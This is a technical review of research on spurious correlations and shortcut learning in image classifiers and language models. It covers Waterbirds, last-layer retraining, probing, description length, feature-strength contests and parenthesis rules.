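Collecting more data doesn't help if the people collecting it have a bias. If they throw out a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and look for another one, the share of positive reviews among those with the word is 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is one half, however many reviews they collect.

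The counts describe the data, so Gardner and colleagues also checked whether trained models reflect them. They used a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given only a single word as input, a model assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to the matching label for words with a high z than for words with a low one. On a second dataset, the difference was only about 2 points. This is some evidence that models use these associations, but one-word inputs are so unlike the training data that they may exaggerate or hide how a model uses the associations in full sentences.

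Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the problem as a fault in the predictor. An analyst first names something, Z, that should not affect the answer. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

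In Waterbirds, anyone can check whether a classifier relies on the background by pasting the same duck onto a lake and then into a forest. With most data, nobody can produce the second version, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which patterns an invariant predictor must show on ordinary data, which depend on the causal relationships in that data.

- If the label causes the input, as the type of bird determines what the bird looks like, the predictions must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label. A classifier must then be right about waterbirds as often on land as on water. A gap between these two groups is therefore a direct sign that invariance has failed.
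- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. An example is predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, where Z is the tone of the review and people who buy books tend both to write cheerful reviews and to vote generously.

Enforcing the wrong pattern makes a classifier worse. A perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" for 85% of the training pictures with water and 2% of those with land, because those are the shares that show waterbirds. Forcing the two shares to be equal would make it misclassify some pictures. Even the right pattern is necessary but not sufficient for invariance to Z, so a predictor can show it and still change its answer when someone changes Z.

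The three definitions classify "amazing" differently. Suppose the word is as common in positive reviews after deployment as it was in training, and the same holds for negative reviews. The word is a core feature under the first definition, and a classifier that relies on it will keep working. It is spurious under Gardner and colleagues' definition, because the word alone still predicts the label. Under Veitch and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the choice of Z. If Z is the film's genre and fans of every genre use the word equally often, a classifier can rely on it and still be invariant to genre. If horror fans use it more than others, a change of genre would change how often the word appears, and a classifier that relies on it could fail.

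Some of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" helps a machine sort reviews accurately, and object only to treating this as evidence that it understands language. When predicting errors, anyone can apply their definition before deployment, but it flags many words that may never cause a mistake. The definition based on shift identifies the features that matter, but only someone who already knows the new distribution can apply it. Veitch and colleagues' approach requires a person to name Z, but it covers a whole family of shifts. They prove that if the label causes the input, and a shift changes only the non-causal link between the label and Z, then the invariant predictor that does best in training is also the best invariant predictor after the shift.

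### Refitting the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that image classifiers that rely on the background can still have learned the target feature. Much of the evidence came from the Waterbirds dataset. The researchers trained the same kind of network on several versions of it, then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on birds against plain grey.

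| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three rows differ in the strength of the correlation, and worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by more than 50 points across them. This is strong evidence that the networks use the background. Yet all of them recognise the birds about equally well on grey backgrounds, including the network trained without any mismatched pictures.

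The network in the last row was trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from them that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures is about the same as that of the network trained on the 95% version. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower this accuracy as much as a misleading correlation does, so a low score does not by itself show which of the two is the cause.

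The researchers also found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". Reducing the forest's effect from −3 to −1 would raise the total to 1 and correct the answer, without the network learning anything new about ducks.

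Refitting the last layer aims to do this by training a new one on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the background is a useful clue when the mix of pictures stays the same. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

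Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used refitting to find out why group DRO works. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and had hardly improved the features themselves. On their other datasets too, no special training method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points after refitting.

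Three papers report 60.0%, 68.8% and 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, even though all three used the same type of network, pretrained on ImageNet. A difference of a few points between methods in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

A refitted last layer is a kind of probe, but it replaces the old last layer, so the repaired network uses the information the probe finds.

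The earlier layers do not always hold enough information for refitting to work. Most of these networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them a good deal about birds, so *Last Layer Re-Training* also tested networks without earlier training. Their pictures had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, which determined the right answer. When the digit matched the answer in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the answer in 99% of training pictures, refitting worked well even for cars and trucks. Refitting can therefore fail when the shortcut has no exceptions and is far easier to learn than the target feature.

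Image classifiers can also rely on texture. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape in 21% of cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

### When exceptions are scarce

Refitting requires images that break the correlation and someone to identify them. In medicine, either may be hard to get. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several remedies using training sets with few such images. Most sets had 800 images, with only 8 from each rare group. The networks started from random weights, without pretraining on ImageNet.

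| Task and spurious feature | Worst group before refitting | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 9.2% | 23.0% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% |

In the datasets in the first four rows, 98% of each class follows the shortcut. The follicle dataset is a real medical dataset that the researchers did not modify. Its smallest group has 93 training images, and refitting gave the best worst-group accuracy on it of all the methods they tried.

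This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the conditions were harder in several ways. Except on the follicles, the new last layer was trained on only 32 images. These came from the training set, which most of the networks already classified perfectly, whereas the earlier work used images from outside it. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made refitting less effective. They also didn't test Waterbirds. But a hospital with eight examples of an exception may have none to hold back from training, so the figures in this table are the relevant ones for it.

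The most consistent remedy in their comparison was to create new exceptions to the shortcut. A program edits each picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the edit changed the real class. If it didn't, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. On the squares, this raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on balanced data, so the result depends on having a source of correct answers that doesn't rely on the shortcut.

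Labelling the groups is a separate obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried to find them automatically by clustering maps of which pixels had driven each answer, but for four of their nine datasets the clusters were not good enough to use. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) avoids group labels by looking for shortcuts in the network's activations. It takes held-out pictures that the network assigns to one class, some rightly and some wrongly, and searches for a small set of directions that these pictures share and that are enough to produce that answer. It then retrains the last layer so that these directions no longer lead to the right label. A vector can represent a shortcut that is hard to put into words, such as a pattern in a few pixels, but without a name it gives an engineer little idea of which new pictures the network may misclassify.

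### Forecasting accuracy without new labels

An engineer often has plenty of pictures from the new distribution but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy without those labels. One sets a confidence threshold using labelled data from the old distribution, and takes the share of new pictures above the threshold as the predicted accuracy. Another checks how often different classifiers agree.

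*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these predictors on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracies. It called a predictor effective on a dataset if this correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | Change from training | Effective predictors | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
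| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 9 of 10 | 0.75 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 0.71 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 1 of 10 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0 of 10 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 1 of 10 | −0.25 |

The backgrounds change in NICO++ too, so a change of background alone does not make the predictors fail. Yu and colleagues suggest that they fail when the spurious feature is strongly linked to the label. A network that has learned this link gives confident wrong answers on the exceptions. If it assigns 99% probability to "landbird" for a duck in a bamboo forest, a predictor that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will count that answer as correct.

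That can't be the whole explanation for Waterbirds, where two of the predictors had correlations of −0.96 and −0.88 and so ranked the models almost exactly backwards. Both compare the mix of predicted labels on the new pictures with the mix of true labels in the old data, where about 23% of the birds are waterbirds. But every bird in the new set is a waterbird. A perfect classifier would label 100% of them waterbirds, 77 points from the old mix, while a classifier that got every picture wrong would label 0% of them waterbirds, only 23 points away. These predictors would therefore rank the worse classifier higher. They probably failed here more because the test used a single class than because of the spurious correlation.

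Yu and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two causes. They took five predictors that do not need a mix of classes and applied them to one class at a time from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with no strong spurious correlation of this kind. The predictors' average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, whereas on Waterbirds the five averaged about 0.29. So the single class does not explain why these five failed on Waterbirds, though PACS differs from Waterbirds in other ways too. A cleaner test would be to train on Waterbirds with balanced backgrounds and check whether the predictors worked better.

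One predictor, which compares a classifier's average confidence on old and new data, did rank the Waterbirds models well, with a correlation of 0.83. On the chest X-rays, though, its correlation was −0.75, and an engineer without labels could not tell whether a new case was like Waterbirds or like the X-rays.

An engineer who knows that the classifier relies on the background can label a few dozen pictures of waterbirds in forests and measure the error rate on them.

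### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

There is support for choosing the model that does best on data like the training set. The predictor based on agreement between classifiers relies on a pattern seen across many models, in which accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data lie close to a straight line, as do the rates at which pairs of models agree. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it had a correlation above 0.9 on ten of the 29 datasets. Izmailov and colleagues also found a linear relation between a network's average accuracy on familiar data and its worst-group accuracy after refitting.

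But that relation holds after refitting, so it supports the view that more accurate networks learn better features, not that they give those features enough weight. The relation reverses on Waterbirds when we compare results before and after refitting. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The agreement predictor also has exceptions, though an average over all 29 datasets would make it look fairly dependable. Its correlation was 0.47 on Waterbirds and negative on two medical datasets, −0.53 for the chest X-rays and −0.64 for tissue samples from different hospitals.

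Delzer and Bender (2026) made two versions of each of four datasets. Both classes followed the shortcut in one version, and only one class did in the other.

| Dataset | Both classes: validation | Both classes: groups weighted equally | One class: validation | One class: groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 97.5% | 51.1% | 92.0% | 68.1% |
| Smiling | 94.0% | 51.3% | 77.5% | 59.4% |
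| Blond hair | 92.0% | 72.7% | 89.0% | 76.2% |
| Cancer in tissue | 99.0% | 55.3% | 88.5% | 75.4% |

"Validation" is average accuracy on held-out data with the same correlation as the training set. The other columns give accuracy on new pictures, with all four groups counted equally. In all four cases, the version with higher validation accuracy did worse on the new pictures, because a stronger shortcut makes the validation data easier to classify but the exceptions harder. These comparisons are between models trained on different data, so they don't contradict the linear relationship between validation accuracy and accuracy on new data that researchers often find among models trained on the same data. But a model can score 99% on validation data and do little better than chance on a balanced mix.

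Worst-group accuracy on the validation data would have revealed the problem, but only roughly. Each rare group had only two images, so a network's accuracy on it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this made worst-group accuracy unreliable for choosing between corrected models.

It also covers only the groups that someone thought to list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a limit on methods such as group DRO when the list is incomplete. However the population is divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, so the method gains nothing, or the method has an optimal solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The proof does not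 establish that every omitted group does worse, or by how much.

They also measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in hospital data, without group labels for training or for choosing a model. On records of patients with acute heart disease, ordinary training gave 95.1% accuracy on average and 93.3% on the worst-performing group by age and gender. On intensive care records, it gave 80.0% and 72.1%. These gaps are far smaller than in Waterbirds, whose designers had planted the correlation. A new method, which corrects the network along the directions in its activations where errors concentrate, raised worst-group accuracy on the intensive care records by 6.1 points. But invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed to avoid spurious correlations, lowered worst-group accuracy on the heart patients to 89.9%.

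## Predicting which of two correlated features a classifier follows

The Waterbirds classifiers had learned what the birds look like but gave too much weight to the background, which is why refitting the last layer helped. Language models can also give too much weight to irrelevant features of a sentence. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which of two features a language model will follow when both correlate with the right answer in training.

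The research started from a puzzle about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A probe could identify who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. But after BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its answers seemed to depend only on whether the two sentences shared the same words.

### Judging sentences by shared words

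In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't entail that hypothesis, although it contains the same words as the first premise.

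McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers use a word-overlap heuristic, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MultiNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that support this heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

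The researchers generated 30,000 new pairs from templates, named HANS, to find out what the classifiers had learned. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the right answer is "entailment" for only half of the pairs. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on that half. On the other half, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of sentence, but it was wrong on every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

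Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem, so the classifiers could learn to tell at least some of the sentences apart.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found a related weakness in later language models, which relied on correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. The researchers call their results for two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 4, speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on. They also left out models that reason step by step before answering.

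### Probes and their controls

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn a property from its own training examples instead of reading it off the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

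| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but it can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The low selectivity may reflect the activations more than the probe, because any activations that identify the word make its random tag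 easy to look up.

Even a selective probe can find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained inference classifiers on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on one of these models could still tell past from present with 83% accuracy, the same as a probe on a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information probably came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When models started from random word vectors, accuracy was only 60% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

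Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still guess a hidden word in a sentence, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

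| Property | Probe accuracy | Hidden words guessed | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech and phrase starts, but BERT depended heavily on parts of speech and hardly at all on phrase starts. The two accuracies are not quite comparable, since always giving the most common answer would score 32% on parts of speech and 59% on phrase starts. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still use information about phrases in some other form.

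### Measuring the effort of learning a feature

A probe can read two features with high accuracy even though one takes far more data to learn. To account for this difference, Lovering and colleagues used a measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020).

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on those. The probe then predicts the next block of labels, and Alice sends only what Bob needs to correct its predictions. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If there are K possible labels and the first block has t₁ of them, the total is

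description length = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability that the current probe gives to each later label)

For example, eight yes-or-no labels could be sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the feature is easy, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, which adds 0.64 and 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.9. If the feature is hard, these probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 6.9 bits, compared with 8 bits for sending all the labels uncompressed.

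Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, can distinguish cases that accuracy does not. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the parts of speech.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue for a similar change of purpose. They score a representation by how much it helps a probe learn a task, with a penalty for needless complexity, and choose the best probe for each representation. Some earlier studies that compared only accuracy had found random representations as good as trained ones. With the new score, random representations did worse than trained ones on all 28 tasks they tried.

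### Ease of learning against counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues expected two quantities to determine whether a model uses the target feature. One is relative extractability, the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to learn. The other is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature. These examples are evidence against relying on the spurious feature.

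They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network with no earlier training. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they used four target features.

| Target feature | Description length | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 kilobits | about 1.3 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 kilobits | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 kilobits | 0.001 |
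| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 kilobits | 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with counterexamples. When the target was the number 1, the network made no errors on new counterexamples even with only 0.1% replaced. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the training set.

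The long description lengths are only a rough guide. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 200 kilobits, and two of these features took more than that. Lovering and colleagues found that the probes had overfitted the small early blocks.

For language, the researchers used 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the target feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one, so it is a counterexample. For each dataset and model, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect results. The more extractable the target feature was, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82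 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some datasets where the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models learned it without any counterexamples.

These correlations are strong for BERT, but the test was less demanding than it may appear. It is hard to write sentences with only the target feature, so Lovering and colleagues measured its description length by training the model to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features. That distinction is much of what the model had to learn in the main experiment. They also updated all of the model's weights during this training, so the measure reflects how easily the model learns a feature, not just what its original activations contain. For RoBERTa, the ratio was hardly a better predictor than the description length of the spurious feature alone. The researchers also note that they have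 not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

Lovering and colleagues did not measure extractability for entailment, so their account of the puzzle is a plausible extension of these results. BERT's activations may contain information about who did what, but it may be much harder to learn from than shared words. The 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI are also less than 0.07% of its training pairs, a smaller share than any that Lovering and colleagues added.

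### Features that are easy before training

Hermann and Lampinen found in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) that an untrained network gives some indication of which feature it will favour after training. They made pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. Probes could read colour best from the activations of untrained image networks, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly. When the two features were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape.

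A network could rely more on an easy feature even when a harder one matched the label more often. This happened with strings of ones and zeros, where the hard feature, which depended on whether two values differed, matched the label 90% of the time and the easy feature matched it 80% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, how easily the network can extract the feature. A sensible classifier should make some use of any feature that carries information, so the paper defines shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the less predictive feature than the best possible classifier would. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square each gave a clue to the label. An image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour,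 even when it was the less reliable clue. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may help to explain the Waterbirds results.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that availability causes no such bias in a linear network but does in a network with a common kind of nonlinear unit. One of the assumptions is that the examples in each class vary little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider that assumption risky for real data, and show that a linear network can favour a shortcut without it. Suppose the examples form separate clusters, with the centres at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster holds a share π of the data and the average variance within clusters is σ², the network gives that cluster's direction a weight of size

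π / (σ² + π)

With a variance of 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, which are almost equal. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Hermann and colleagues made one feature larger, while Lim and colleagues made one cluster more common. But Lim and colleagues' result suggests that the problem has sources other than nonlinearity.

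Which feature a classifier follows also depends on the data. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures followed shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet usually favour texture. The training method may matter too. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reports that the feature followed depends on the rule for updating the weights.

Extractability measured after fine-tuning can mislead researchers about which feature a model relies on. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied versions of BERT trained to resist the word-overlap heuristic. One method made the model rely less on the heuristic, raising accuracy on the HANS pairs that break it from 39% to 75%. But the method also made word overlap easier to extract from the model's activations. A probe could compress the overlap labels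 by a factor of 4.8, up from 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### One strength for each feature

A 2026 study of text classifiers tried to predict which of two correlated features a classifier follows, using a single number for each feature, its strength. Suppose all the training passages with label X are Spanish code and all those with label Y are English prose. A classifier can label every training example correctly by recognising either the language or whether the passage is code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which it has learned.

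The researchers did this for 37 features, including all capitals, confident or hedged wording, medical subjects, lying and sycophancy. They could build 663 pairs and trained on each pair twice, for example once with Spanish code against English prose and once with English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. For each contest, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and separately trained a linear probe on its activations averaged over the passage.

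They measured each result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The margin is the average log-odds over the two kinds of test passage, counted as positive if the classifier follows feature A and negative if it follows feature B. The model of feature strength is

margin(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Suppose language has a strength of 7 and code a strength of 4. The predicted margin is 3 nats (natural-log units), so the classifier should favour the label that fits the language by odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. If hedging has a strength of 2, the classifier should favour language over hedging by 5 nats, or about 148 to 1, even if nobody has tested that pair.

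To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to all the others, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |

This is strong evidence that strengths predict the winner in new combinations of familiar features. It doesn't show that anyone can predict the strength of a new feature, because each feature in a missing pair had already appeared in dozens of other contests. Simpler predictors were much less accurate. One based on passage length was right 53% of the time, and one based on vocabulary was right about 67% of the time.

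For the probe, there is a good reason why a difference of strengths should work. Write m for the average activations, and suppose that Spanish adds a vector a while English subtracts it, and that code adds b while prose subtracts it. The two training classes are then centred on m + a + b and m − a − b, so a simple probe points along a + b. Spanish prose lies at m + a − b, and its score relative to m is

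(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe follows the language. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. In the experiments, this distance predicted the probe's strengths well, so an engineer could estimate them without running any contests. It predicted strengths in fine-tuning less well, because a random string planted once in a passage could be much stronger than its effect on the average activations would suggest.

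An AI system ran most of the experiments, which a person had designed, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry is how the passages were generated.

### Where a single number falls short

Reversing the correlation between two features makes no difference to the simple probe above, because the algebra gives the same answer. But it sometimes changes which feature a fine-tuned model learns, so strength is not all that matters. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones followed mood, while one trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones followed confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one the model followed. These changes happened more often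 when the two features were correlated in the activations, but the researchers could not find a rule that predicted them.

A feature's strength also depends on the training method. The researchers describe the strengths for probes and for fine-tuning as only weakly correlated. The rank correlation was 0.63 over all 37 features, down from 0.87 over an earlier set of 21, because the two methods disagree most about the planted strings and the safety-related features added later. Rankings from a single method were more consistent across models. On a sample of 100 pairs, rankings in four other models correlated with those in Qwen3-1.7B at 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

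An engineer who wants the classifier to learn the weaker feature can name it in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain. This usually moved a fine-tuned model towards the named feature but barely moved the probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected the activations. Making the weaker feature more extreme had similar effects, shifting the fine-tuned model by an average of 3.7 nats and the probe by 0.2.

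Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. In one contest, the model was trained to separate emotional, false passages from neutral, truthful ones. It then followed the tone and grouped an unemotional passage with the truthful ones, although every sentence in it was false. If a company trained a sycophancy monitor on conversations in which every flattered user was plainly looking for approval, the monitor could learn to recognise such users and miss flattery of anyone else. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness, and naming the feature in the prompt worked well even for lying.

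When two features were close in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuned models used neither and gave the same label to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed.

### Adding exceptions to the training data

In these tests, the two features coincided in every training passage, which is rare in practice. When the researchers added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues could not have distinguished the effect of number from that of share, because they kept the size of each training set fixed.

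The researchers also tried adding one missing group, such as English code labelled as code, and testing on the group still missing, Spanish prose. This shifted the classifier towards the weaker feature for nearly every pair, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and it handled the last group correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the strengths differed by more than about 13 nats, mostly with features such as lying. An engineer who knows the strengths could therefore estimate whether one extra group is likely to be enough.

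Real training data often contain some examples in which a cue is present but the correct label is not the usual one for that cue, such as negative reviews containing "amazing". *UNMASK* (2026) uses these examples to check a trained text classifier. If the classifier gives them the usual label significantly more often than it does a control group without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. A classifier that has memorised its training examples could pass this test and still fail on new ones, so the same comparison on held-out examples would be safer.

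## Predicting which rule a model applies to new parenthesis strings

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) set up a competition like those between features, but between two exact rules about parentheses. They then used each network's internal activity on strings where the rules agree to try to predict which rule it would apply where they disagree.

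### Two rules that agree on every training string

Each input is a string of up to 40 opening and closing parentheses, and the network answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the parentheses must also pair up properly, so that none closes before its partner has opened. Let d(j) be the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones among the first j symbols. For a string of n symbols, the rules are

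counting: d(n) = 0

nesting: d(n) = 0, and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j

The string "())(" has running counts of 1, 0, −1 and 0. It satisfies the counting rule because the count ends at zero, but breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol, where the count is negative. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

| String | Counting | Nesting | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | training data |
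| ((() | false | false | training data |
| )( | true | false | new data only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can classify them all correctly with either rule. The 1,000 new strings satisfy only the counting rule. A network accepts all of them if it counts and rejects all of them if it checks nesting, so the share it rejects indicates which rule it applies.

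The researchers trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. They varied the number of attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the training data, and the weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. Every model got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On the new strings, models that differed only in their starting weights or data order could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share they rejected.

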